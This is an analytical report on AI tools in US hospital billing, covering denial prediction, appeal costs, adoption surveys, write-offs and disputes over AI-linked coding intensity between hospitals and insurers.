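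To find the rules, the software cuts the policy documents into overlapping passages of about 1,200 characters and labels each with its context, such as the insurer and the benefit. It then runs a keyword search to find exact codes and terms, and a search by meaning to find passages that express the same idea in other words.

The software merges the top 30 results from each search using reciprocal rank fusion. The usual formula adds 1/(k + rank) to a passage's score for each list it appears in, where k is a constant, often 60. With k at 60, a passage that ranks fifth in both lists scores higher (2/65, or 0.031) than one that ranks first in only one list (1/61, or 0.016). The coordinator receives the five best passages and cites them by identifier. Another component then removes patients' details and insurers' names from the report.

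The researchers tested the system on 100 high-risk claims from a synthetic dataset, using fictional insurers' policies. Of 216 policy citations, 214 pointed to passages that the search had returned. On average, 98 percent of the numbers in a report matched the evidence the coordinator had received.

Neither measure tests whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the paper's worked example, the claim is to a fictional insurer called Harvest Grove, but the system cites coverage rules from a document labeled with the names of three other insurers. The test counts those citations as valid, but a real insurer could dismiss them. The system also recommends shortening the claim's processing time as the most effective step, which doesn't help a hospital whose claim has already been denied.

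Campos and colleagues built the system to predict and prevent denials. They did not use it to write or file appeals, and they did not test it on real claims or compare it with billing staff.

### Do AI-written appeals win more often?

A good test would randomly assign similar denials to staff with and without the software, then compare how many denials insurers reverse and how much they pay. The study of kidney letters graded their quality but didn't measure how insurers responded.

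A vendor's own success rate is weak evidence that its product helps win appeals. A company that won 80 percent of its Medicare Advantage prior authorization appeals would only have matched the 2024 average. KFF found that success rates ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, so a vendor's rate depends partly on which insurers its customers deal with.

How often insurers reverse denials on appeal depends just as much on the type of care. Medicare Advantage companies reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general. In a companion study, the American Hospital Association reports, the rate was 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term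 care hospitals.

Comparing a hospital's success rate before and after it adopts AI is also misleading, because writing letters faster changes which denials it appeals. Suppose a hospital has 200 denials with a 90 percent chance of reversal and 300 with a 50 percent chance. Without AI, staff have time to appeal only the first group, and they win 180, or 90 percent. If software lets them appeal both groups, they win 330 of 500, or 66 percent. The success rate falls even though the letters are no worse and the hospital wins 150 more cases. The rate could also rise without better letters if the software helped staff avoid hopeless cases.

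Federal data suggest that the denials people appeal are much easier to overturn than denials in general. Inspectors reviewed a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies issued in 2019 and found that 13 percent of the coverage denials and 18 percent of the payment denials were for requests that met the rules for approval, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). Yet when patients or providers appealed prior authorization denials that year, plans reversed more than 80 percent. Some appeals succeed because they add a missing document, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that appealed every denial shouldn't expect to win 80 percent of the time. In an earlier Commonwealth Fund analysis, Medicare Advantage appeals had increased while the share that succeeded had fallen, as one would expect if the additional cases were weaker.

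Independent reviewers in New York overturned 38 percent of the denials that reached them in 2019 and almost 53 percent in 2025, and the number of appeals also grew, Healthcare Dive reports. AI drafting tools spread during those years, but the researchers didn't study why the rate rose, and insurers may instead have issued more bad denials. Over the whole period, reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of 51,394 cases, according to MHANYS, a New York mental health association. A study of four states found almost the same rate, 46 percent, for 2019 to 2023, but about two-thirds of its cases came from New York, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, so it adds little independent confirmation.

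### Tools for patients

Several organizations now help patients write their own appeals. Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit, has a free tool that analyzes the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to Stateline's *AI vs. AI*. Claimable also drafts appeals for patients. Sheer Health uses AI and human staff to answer billing questions for free, and charges patients who want it to handle a dispute.

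Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. He and his doctor appealed without success, and a letter he drafted with a chatbot also failed. A company called Sheer Health then found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later.

Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard, told Stateline that patients may not notice when an impressive letter misstates the medical facts. A hospital can have a nurse check the draft, but a patient working alone usually can't. Patients who appeal may create some work for the hospital, since they often need records or a supporting letter from their doctor. If they win, the hospital or doctor may get paid without filing an appeal.

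### When an appeal is worth its cost

A hospital gains from an appeal, on average, if the chance of winning multiplied by the amount at stake exceeds the cost:

expected gain = chance of winning × amount − cost.

The average coding denial was worth $631 in 2024, according to an industry report cited by the American Hospital Association. Premier puts the average cost of contesting a denial at $57.23, so contesting a coding denial of average value would be worthwhile if the chance of winning were above 9 percent. Hospitals leave many denials unappealed, even though by this arithmetic they should already contest most coding denials.

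Averages can make appeals look more worthwhile than many of them are, because a few large denials can raise the average amount well above the typical one, and a clinical appeal can cost far more than $57. Hospitals may also lack the staff to file every appeal that would pay for itself.

An appeal still costs money even if software writes the letter for almost nothing. If each appeal requires one set of attachments and two status inquiries, those tasks cost $33.14 by hand or $11.79 electronically, based on CAQH labor costs reproduced by the American Hospital Association. Dividing the cost by the chance of winning gives the smallest denial worth contesting.

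| Cost of the appeal | 80% chance of winning | 40% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $57.23 (Premier's average) | $72 | $143 | $572 |
| $33.14 (free letter, other steps by hand) | $41 | $83 | $331 |
| $11.79 (free letter, other steps electronic) | $15 | $29 | $118 |

The hospital would appeal the pneumonia patient's denial with or without the software. If a nurse spends three hours on the case at $60 an hour, the appeal costs $180, while a 60 percent chance of recovering $4,000 is worth $2,400 on average. The software would only reduce the nurse's time.

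Automating appeal letters could change a hospital's decision on whether to contest a $100 denial with a 40 percent chance of reversal. At Premier's figure for the cost of each appeal, contesting 10,000 of these denials would lose the hospital about $172,000. If the letters were free, it would gain $69,000, or $282,000 if the other steps were electronic too. But if a nurse spent ten minutes checking each letter, at $10 a letter, the hospital would lose $31,000 in the first case and gain $182,000 in the second.

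## What hospitals have gained from the tools so far

About half of US hospitals use AI for some part of billing, but far fewer use it widely. Insurers paid hospitals about two days faster in 2025 than in 2024, but they also permanently denied more claims. There is less evidence on costs, because hospitals that discuss their results rarely publish their cost to collect before and after adopting AI, and the largest savings that companies forecast cover much more than billing.

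### How many hospitals use AI for billing

The best count of hospitals using AI comes from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which the federal health IT office helps fund. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers responses from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. Fifty-three percent used AI to simplify or automate billing, 45 percent to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, and 30 percent to generate prior authorizations. Ambient scribes were the most common use, at 73 percent.

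Hospitals ticked every use that applied on the survey form, so a hospital with one pilot in one clinic counts the same as one that runs every record through the software. The form's example of billing automation was "propensity to pay," a score for how likely a patient is to pay a bill, which doesn't require a language model. The form also had no box for appeals or claim status checks, although McKinsey's Michael Peterson told Loeffler that many hospitals first tried AI on back-end work of this kind.

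Hospitals' use of predictive AI (software that calculates risks and probabilities) for billing has grown quickly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2024. Hospitals with predictive AI made up 66 percent of all hospitals in 2023 and 71 percent in 2024, so billing use across all hospitals rose from about 24 percent to about 43 percent. It reached 53 percent in 2025, but the earlier surveys counted only tools connected to the electronic health record, so growth from 2024 to 2025 may have been slower than these numbers suggest. Chang and colleagues also note that some of the largest jumps came from hospital systems adopting a tool across many hospitals at once.

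Hospital use of generative AI, which includes language models, roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, counting only tools built into the health record. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used such tools in 2024, and the comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent. The 2025 figure of 77 percent uses a broader definition, so it also needs adjusting before it can be compared with 2024.

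After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that those with operating margins in the top fifth were 11 percentage points more likely than others to use some kind of AI. Members of a hospital system were 13 points more likely to use it than independent hospitals, and hospitals using Epic, the leading health record software, were 17 points more likely than those using other products.

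### From pilots to connected processes

A hospital can explore AI, pilot it in one department, use one tool routinely, or connect several tools so that each passes its work to the next. Surveys often group these stages together. *AI in revenue cycle is delivering results across healthcare* (Crosson, Greenwald and colleagues) cites market data in which 80 percent of health systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for the revenue cycle. That figure could include systems whose finance chiefs had only seen a sales demonstration.

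In their own 2026 survey for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, between 20 and 40 percent of organizations, depending on the task, used an AI tool across most of their sites, departments or clinicians. The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a professional body for hospital finance staff, found similar results in February 2026. Loeffler reports that 27 percent of HFMA's respondents said their organizations were deploying AI at scale across several functions, and 53 percent said theirs were running pilots in selected areas.

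| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use of AI | Who paid or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | April–October 2025 | 2,203 hospitals | 53% for billing, 45% for codes, 30% for prior authorization | Hospital association, with federal funding |
| HFMA | February 2026 | 95 finance professionals | 53% piloting, 27% at scale in several functions | HFMA, with support from vendors, consultants and a bank |
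| Oliver Wyman | 2026 | More than 200 decision-makers and 90 users | 20–40% in broad use, by task | Consulting firm |

HFMA's survey had only 95 respondents, so its 27 percent represents about 26 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. The survey's supporters include SuperDial, which sells AI agents for these tasks. Oliver Wyman also surveyed doctors' groups, urgent care centers and surgery centers, so its range doesn't describe hospitals alone.

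None of these surveys measures how many hospitals have connected their processes so that coding, denial and record systems share information. With that connection, software coding the pneumonia patient's respiratory failure could flag that her plan often disputes the diagnosis, then gather her oxygen readings and attach them to the claim before the plan denies it. A hospital whose staff copy results between three separate tools could still truthfully report AI "at scale across multiple functions."

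Spending suggests that most hospitals have made only limited use of AI. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, estimated from a survey of 700 executives that health systems spent about $1 billion on AI in 2025, according to the Reuters reporters Roy and S K. That is about $160,000 for each of the roughly 6,200 hospitals that received the American Hospital Association's survey, and it covers every use of AI, including scribes. Spending varies widely among hospitals, but the average would pay for only two or three billing clerks.

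### Measured results

The most useful measure of savings is cost to collect, but it can mislead. A hospital that spends $35 million on its revenue cycle and collects $1 billion has a cost to collect of 3.5 percent. If AI cuts the spending to $28 million, the figure falls to 2.8 percent. It also falls, to 3.2 percent, if the hospital negotiates higher prices and collects $1.1 billion without any change in staff or work. Claims handled per employee can also mislead, because it rises when a hospital sends its hardest accounts to an outside company. To credit AI with an improvement, a hospital would have to publish both parts of the ratio and say what else changed.

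Most public success stories don't compare results before and after automation. The American Hospital Association's *Why Automating the Revenue Cycle Isn't Enough*, sponsored by the consulting firm Guidehouse, presents Northwestern Medicine and Genesis Healthcare System as models. Both standardized their procedures before adding automation, but the article gives no before-and-after figures for cost, denials or staff time. Vendors often report activity instead. Adonis, which sells AI agents to health systems, makes tens of thousands of automated calls to insurers each week, according to *3 ways AI is changing the healthcare revenue cycle* (Gayton, 2026). The number of calls doesn't show how many staff hours they save or how many claims are paid because of them.

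Crosson and colleagues claim measurable gains, but the strongest one they cite, a cut of nearly 46 percent in coding time, seems to come from the Scandinavian trial of a coding assistant rather than from the organizations they surveyed. McKinsey's figure of a 30 to 60 percent cut in cost to collect is a forecast.

The broadest before-and-after data cover about 2,300 hospitals and come from Kodiak Solutions, which sells financial software and services to hospitals. Insurers took an average of 57.4 days to pay these hospitals in 2024 and 55.2 days in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025*. The typical wait for payment from insurers and patients combined fell by 2.3 days.

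The median final denial rate rose from 2.5 percent to 2.7 percent over the same period, according to Kodiak Solutions' March 2026 press release, *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials*. Nearly all of the increase came from clinical denials, which cover missing authorizations and disputes over medical necessity. Hospitals also overturned a slightly smaller share of initial denials.

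The extra denials probably cost more than the faster payments were worth. A hospital that collects $1 billion a year and is paid 2.3 days sooner gets a one-time increase in cash of about $6.3 million, which at 5 percent interest is worth about $315,000 a year. If final denials rise by 0.2 percent of revenue, the hospital loses $2 million every year.

Kodiak doesn't separate hospitals that use AI from those that don't, so these data can't show whether AI sped up payment or kept denials from rising further. They also don't measure how many people did the work.

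### What HCA and UnitedHealth expect to save

HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain, expects to save about $400 million in 2026. Roy and S K attribute the savings to "AI initiatives" and note that HCA uses AI to automate revenue management and doctors' paperwork. Mike Marks, HCA's chief financial officer, described the source more broadly, telling analysts in January that the money would come from "resiliency initiatives," according to Fierce Healthcare's *HCA Healthcare unveils bullish 2026 guidance despite $600M-$900M ACA exchanges hit*. When asked for detail, he listed revenue integrity, capacity management and savings on fixed and variable costs.

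Of these, revenue integrity is the closest to billing. It means making sure that the hospital charges for everything it provided and receives the full amount. Improving it can bring in more money without reducing anyone's work. Capacity management concerns how fully a hospital uses its beds and staff, which has little to do with claims. In another Reuters report, Ananthan and Santhosh describe the $400 million simply as cost savings to offset the expiry of federal insurance subsidies. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, calls the effort a multi-year program and quotes HCA's chief executive, Sam Hazen, describing cost control as part of the company's culture, so some of the savings would probably have happened without AI. None of these accounts includes a figure for billing, so the $400 million can't be used as an estimate of what AI saves in the revenue cycle.

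UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest health insurer, says AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. It also hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI that year, so its spending would exceed that year's savings. Roy and S K report that its insurance arm has spent on AI mainly to improve customers' experience, such as by guiding patients to better doctors. The company has given no figure for claims work. An insurer's savings don't reduce a hospital's costs, which could rise if the insurer uses its faster software to challenge more bills.

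### The $132 billion in write-offs

In November 2026, Kodiak estimated that US hospitals wrote off $132 billion in 2025, nearly 18 percent more than in 2024, even though budgets for revenue cycle technology had grown. A write-off is money that a hospital has given up trying to collect. LaPointe (2026) reported the estimate for Healthcare Dive in *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle*. The numbers don't support a conclusion as strong as that headline, which has become a convenient summary of AI's record in hospital finance.

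Most of the money hospitals write off has little to do with disputes with insurers. *Hospitals Wrote Off an Estimated $132 Billion in Bad Debt* (Terzo, 2026) reports that final denials amounted to about 3 percent of hospitals' net revenue and bad debt to about 7 percent. Bad debt is what hospitals billed and never collected, mainly from patients. At those proportions, denials made up about $40 billion of the $132 billion total and bad debt about $92 billion. If AI had prevented a tenth of the final denials, which would be a substantial achievement, it would have saved about $4 billion. The total grew by about $20 billion, so a saving of that size would have been easy to miss.

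Billing software can do little for a patient who can't afford the bill, but denied claims and unpaid patient bills are partly linked. Kodiak Solutions argued in June 2026 that slow claim decisions and more denials leave patients unsure what they owe and when to pay. An AI tool that resolved claims faster might reduce bad debt a little, though other pressures are larger. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *The Hospital Bad Debt and Charity Care Crisis* cites data from Kaufman Hall, a consulting firm, showing that bad debt and charity care per day were 18 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier.

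The bad debt figure is also hard to reconcile with Kodiak's earlier numbers. In March, Kodiak put the median bad debt rate at 1.3 percent. In the same release, it said that patients owed 7.3 percent of hospitals' net revenue and that hospitals collected 42.4 percent of that, which would leave about 4.2 percent of net revenue unpaid. A bad debt rate of 7 percent would mean patients paid almost nothing of what they owed. The published accounts don't explain the difference, but the November estimate may include bills to uninsured people that the March figures left out, and a national total can differ greatly from a median if a few hospitals have very large losses.

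It is also unclear how much worse the problem became. Terzo writes that both rates "held" at about 3 and 7 percent. If they had stayed exactly the same, an 18 percent rise in write-offs would require hospital revenue to grow by 18 percent, which is implausible for one year. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. If revenue grew by 8 percent, for example, write-offs would have risen from about 9.2 to 10 percent of revenue, and first-year rates of 2.7 and 6.5 percent would still round to 3 and 7. In that case, revenue growth would account for more than 40 percent of the increase in dollars written off.

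Kodiak's national total also isn't enough to support the headline, because it doesn't show what write-offs would have been without AI. They might have reached $135 billion, or might have been no different. Comparing hospitals that use AI with those that don't wouldn't settle the question either, because hospitals with high margins are more likely to adopt AI. A better study would follow similar hospitals that adopted the same tool at different times and check whether each one's denials and costs changed soon after adoption.

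Kodiak has a commercial interest in the subject because a large loss makes its products more attractive. Its interpretation is also flattering to its customers. In the March release, a vice president blamed insurers for the rise in denials and credited hospitals' billing teams with the faster payments.

AI's benefits have not been large enough to show up in hospitals' overall finances. *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge* (LaPointe, 2026), which also draws on Kaufman Hall, reports that nearly half of hospitals and health systems were losing money by November 2026. But write-offs don't measure savings in labor. If software let half as many people process the same claims with the same results, the hospital would write off the same amount.

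### What slows the gains

A tool that automates one step can't save more than that step costs. At the North Carolina health system that Tseng and colleagues studied, the hospital's own billing work made up a little over a third of the cost of billing an inpatient stay. Halving that work would cut the total by 18 percent, before paying for the software. With overhead excluded from the costs, the saving would be 28 percent, still just below the bottom of McKinsey's range. Larger savings require automating several steps, but hospitals' systems often can't pass information to one another.

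Clinical notes, insurers' contracts and payment records may sit in separate programs, some of them decades old. An AI tool from the company that makes a hospital's health record software can usually reach the notes more easily than an outsider's tool. In the analysis by Richwine and colleagues, hospitals with AI tools from their health record company reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than other hospitals that had adopted it, and this easier access may be one reason. But a hospital that waits for its health record company to build a tool depends on that company's schedule.

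Buying from many companies creates other problems. In HFMA's survey, 37 percent of respondents called their relationships with vendors "functional but increasingly complex," and almost one in five called them fragmented and difficult to manage. For each vendor, a hospital has to arrange a contract, a connection to its data and a security review. Gerard Brogan of Northwell Health told Loeffler that some vendors had improved their products after feedback from staff, while others wanted the hospital to accept a tool that didn't solve its problem. Northwell now prefers products it can see working elsewhere, or ones it helps develop in return for a share in the company. This caution reduces the risk of a bad purchase but slows adoption.

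Software can also make a bad process worse. If a registration desk often records the wrong insurer, an AI agent that appeals the resulting denials will work quickly on claims the hospital should have sent to another company. Colleen Hall of Kodiak estimated that revenue cycle teams spend at least three-quarters of their time fixing problems that began at an earlier step. In an interview series for Adonis, Salonia Brown, who runs the revenue cycle at Mount Sinai, used the phrase "digitizing dysfunction" to describe using AI without clear procedures and without someone responsible for the cases it can't finish.

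Checking the output takes up some of the time saved. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write by hand, and checking an AI draft takes five, the apparent saving is 75 percent. But staff have to rewrite the bad drafts:

average time = checking time + share rejected × time by hand.

If they reject 10 percent of drafts, the average is seven minutes, a saving of 65 percent. If they reject 40 percent, the average rises to 13 minutes and the saving falls to 35 percent. A hospital could skip the checking, but about a quarter of HFMA's respondents said their main worry about automation was errors spreading faster than people can catch them.

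Staff also need training to supervise the software. Only 7 percent of the respondents considered their teams very prepared for the skills they would need over the next five years, and another 44 percent said "somewhat prepared." Candice Powers, the chief revenue officer of USA Health in Alabama, described many health systems' billing departments as "almost anemic" in both numbers and skills after decades of cost-cutting. Powers said departments tend to cut the education budget first.

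## Whether AI on both sides removes work or adds it

When AI reduces the work needed to code a diagnosis, request an approval or file an appeal, hospitals can do more of all three. Insurers can respond with more automated review, which gives hospitals more decisions to appeal. Total work falls only if the time saved on each case outweighs the growth in cases. Hospitals now bill for more complex patients than they did a few years ago, and some insurers have begun paying claims at a lower level in response. The net effect on work is still unknown because studies of this contest between hospitals and insurers measure codes and dollars, not staff hours.

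### How faster work can take more hours

The staff time that disputes take up depends on three quantities:

staff hours = cases × share needing a person × hours per case.

Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 disputes a year by hand, at one hour each, and buys software that halves the time. It now files some appeals that weren't worth an hour of work but are worth half an hour. Insurers also have new software and question more claims. Together, these changes raise the number of disputes to 25,000 a year, and the staff work 12,500 hours on them, a quarter more than before.

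| Situation | Disputes | Share needing a person | Hours per case | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10,000 | 100% | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Faster work, more disputes | 25,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 12,500 |
| Software settles 30% alone | 25,000 | 70% | 0.5 | 8,750 |
| Same, but the easy 30% | 25,000 | 70% | 0.6 | 10,500 |

In the third row, the software settles some disputes on its own, and total staff hours fall below the starting point. The last row is more realistic because software settles the easy cases first. If those would have taken staff only 16 minutes each, the remaining cases average 36 minutes (0.6 hours) and the saving disappears. At that average, the software would have to settle more than a third of all disputes on its own to reduce the hospital's total hours.

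Work is more likely to fall where something limits the number of cases. For example, the number of hospital stays limits claims, and the number of denials limits appeals. The insurer's own costs also limit disputes, especially where the law requires a clinician to review each denial. Growth in volume can add little work if the extra cases need almost no human time, as with insurance checks that a billing system runs in large batches.

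The formula also applies to insurers. If a hospital's software files an appeal in two minutes and an insurer's nurse spends 20 minutes answering it, the hospital has saved time partly by creating work for the insurer.

Cheaper coding adds disputes less directly. It can increase the number of diagnoses on each claim, though not the number of claims, and every diagnosis that raises the payment gives the insurer a reason to check the record.

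### Complex stays and postpartum anemia

The most detailed study of this in hospital stays comes from Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes data for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) examined those insurers' commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They included only stays whose DRG has more than one severity level, and counted a stay as complex if its DRG showed a complication or major complication. By this definition, respiratory failure makes the pneumonia patient's stay complex.

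They then separated the tenth of hospitals where the complex share had grown most. The share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent of admissions in that group, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the other hospitals. Choosing hospitals by their growth guarantees a large increase in the top group, and this group started below the rest, so some of its rise may be catching up. But catching up can't explain why it finished well above the rest.

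To test whether care had changed too, Wennberg and colleagues looked at women who had given birth and had a code for acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. At hospitals where use of the code grew by more than 30 percent, the share of maternity patients with it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share who received a transfusion rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals, the coded share rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent, and transfusions stayed at 1.1 percent. About half of the increase in coding at the first group of hospitals brought them level with the second group, and the rest took them above it.

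Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association objects that doctors often treat postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation, so a missing transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong (HFMA's *Payer study* (2026)). The study's own numbers support him, since even hospitals with little growth in the diagnosis gave only about one transfusion for every seven patients with the code. But his objection doesn't explain why the diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and stayed flat at others.

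An audit gives stronger evidence of bad coding. One Blue Cross plan reviewed maternity records from a hospital system where the share coded with anemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria for anemia. However, the system was among the most extreme in the country, and the auditor was an insurer that pays the system's bills. The study omits the number of records reviewed and the exact criteria.

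#### The missing link to AI

Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing of the increase, its concentration in a few hospitals, and vendors' press releases announcing sales to health systems. They did not observe which hospitals used AI, and Digital Health Insights points out that the study doesn't identify the AI tools hospitals used, if they used any. Luke Chalker, Blue Health Intelligence's chief product officer, defended the inference in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, saying that the differences between facilities had no ordinary explanation, such as a public health problem, and coincided with the spread of AI scribes.

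The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. By the first quarter of 2023, the complex share at the fast-growing hospitals had already risen 3.5 percentage points, more than a quarter of the total increase. The study counts 2023 as part of its baseline, before hospitals used much AI. Federal inspectors also found a steady shift toward more expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019. Hospitals have long paid documentation specialists to find missing diagnoses, and starting a new program of this kind could produce the same jump as a new AI tool.

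A better test would compare hospitals before and after they adopted a known tool with similar hospitals that hadn't. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* comes closest. At one facility, the complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in its state. This is weak evidence because it covers a single facility chosen by the insurers' association.

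### Tracing the cost estimates

News reports about the study usually repeat two much larger numbers, $663 million in extra inpatient spending and $1.67 billion in extra outpatient spending. These come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which doesn't explain on its web page how it calculated them. They don't appear in the study, which covers only inpatient claims and so couldn't have produced the outpatient figure. In a press release, the association adds the two numbers up to about $2.3 billion "nationwide" and claims only that this spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

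It isn't clear what period the $2.3 billion total covers. HFMA treats it as the increase over three years, while Becker's *BCBS study* describes the two components as national projections. The total is a claim by one party to the dispute, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the method and period.

The study does contain a smaller figure, $22 million in added maternity spending from the anemia code, but sources also disagree about the period it covers. Wennberg and colleagues describe it as the amount "over the timeline of this analysis," which was three years. The association's web page gives the same amount for one year, and TechTarget gives it for 2023–2024. The researchers may have compared the last year of data with the first, which would make the $22 million the extra spending in the final year. If it covers all three years, the annual average is about $7 million.

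Their broader estimate is more informative. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024 at plans covering about 62 million people, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that increase, or nearly 2 percent of inpatient spending, to coding intensity. They calculated this by estimating what the plans would have paid if the mix of complex and ordinary stays had not changed since the baseline year. This method excludes price increases, but it counts every increase in complexity as a change in coding, including any that came from sicker patients.

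In September 2026, the association published a second analysis, estimating the added cost to its member companies at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny (2026), about 70 percent of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, that moved claims into higher-paying categories. The association noted that a single laboratory value can suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to find. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought technology-enabled upcoding more likely. Upcoding means billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies.

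### What ambient scribes add to doctors' bills

Ambient scribes affect coding even when they aren't used to choose codes. A doctor who discusses four problems with a patient may write down only two, but the scribe records all four. The longer note can support a higher-level code for the same visit.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six large health systems that had announced they used AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest of five levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established patients. At one system, 80 percent of new-patient visits were billed at the top two levels.

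These increases can't be attributed to scribes, because the analysis had no comparison group and most of its seven years came before language-model scribes spread rapidly. The coding rules also changed in 2021, and the level of a visit now depends on the doctor's decisions or total time, with less weight on the history and physical exam. The six systems also look less unusual beside Trilliant's earlier national data, which show that in doctors' offices generally, the fourth-level code for established patients grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits between 2018 and 2023.

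Trilliant considers fraud unlikely, because unrelated health systems or their vendors would have had to conspire. It thinks doctors may have undercoded in the past. But overbilling could happen without a conspiracy. If a vendor adjusts its product to suggest the highest code the rules might allow, all its customers bill more.

A study at UCSF is better evidence because the researchers knew which doctors had scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,565 physicians and 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. The researchers compared how each doctor's billing changed after getting a scribe with how billing changed over the same weeks for doctors without one. Scribe users billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services), worth about $3,044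 per physician a year at Medicare's rates.

Only part of that came from higher coding. Doctors with scribes also saw 0.80 more patients a week, while the value of each visit rose by 0.04 units. For a doctor with 15 visits a week, that increase in value would add 0.6 units a week, or about $1,000 a year. Insurers did not deny a larger share of these doctors' claims. Holmgren and colleagues caution that early users chose to adopt the scribe, and that they can't tell from their data whether the higher values reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

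Other estimates vary widely. A study covered by HIT Consultant (2026) found that scribes brought in about $167 more per clinician each month, while a vendor's case study reported $1,004 a month.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports the largest effect. It covers an academic network that gave its physicians a scribe from the company Abridge at different times. The scribe raised each physician's monthly billed work by about 20 percent. Doctors had five or six more visits a month and billed about three more at the top two levels. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin argue that the shift to higher levels reflects care that doctors actually delivered, because scribes record visits more completely. But more complete notes would also raise the codes for visits in which the care hadn't changed.

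Tseng and colleagues measured 13 minutes of billing work for a primary care visit. At that rate, the five or six additional visits would add more than an hour of billing work per doctor each month, unless software did it.

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, said at a March conference that the truth is probably somewhere between more complex care and higher spending for the same care. Neprash's team is now using Medicare claims to separate the two effects, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

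### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease, and a shift of simple procedures to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder cases in the hospital. The association also argues that AI makes coding more accurate and that changes in coding rules have raised the number of specific, severe diagnoses. Companies that sell AI coding tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

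The association's main statistic is a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, which it presents as a standard measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals calculate that index from the DRGs they bill. If software adds a diagnosis that moves a stay into a higher DRG, the index goes up even when the patient is no sicker, so the index can't show whether coding or illness caused the rise.

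The shift of simple cases to outpatient care is a better explanation. If a hospital stops admitting patients for easy knee replacements, its remaining admissions are more complex on average, even if coding doesn't change. This might account for much of the slow rise across most hospitals. It doesn't explain the maternity data, because women still usually give birth in a hospital. The aging of Medicare patients doesn't explain those data either. Improved documentation could, but the audit suggests that most of the added diagnoses at one hospital system were wrong.

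The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because they challenge hospitals' codes while gaining from extra diagnoses they record themselves. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare reported in 2025 that insurers' upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. Payment rules therefore reward both hospitals and insurers for more intensive coding, though this isn't evidence that hospitals code correctly.

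The fact sheet calls human validation of codes essential. If hospitals keep a person checking every code, every case will still need a person, and the work can shrink only if checking gets faster.

### How insurers respond

An insurer that suspects inflated coding can request the medical record and have someone read it, but reducing the payment automatically is much cheaper. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many office visits billed at the top two levels by one level, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. An Aetna Medicaid plan has introduced similar reviews. The Advisory Board (2026), a research company for health care executives, reports that the average reduction in such programs is about $50 a visit.

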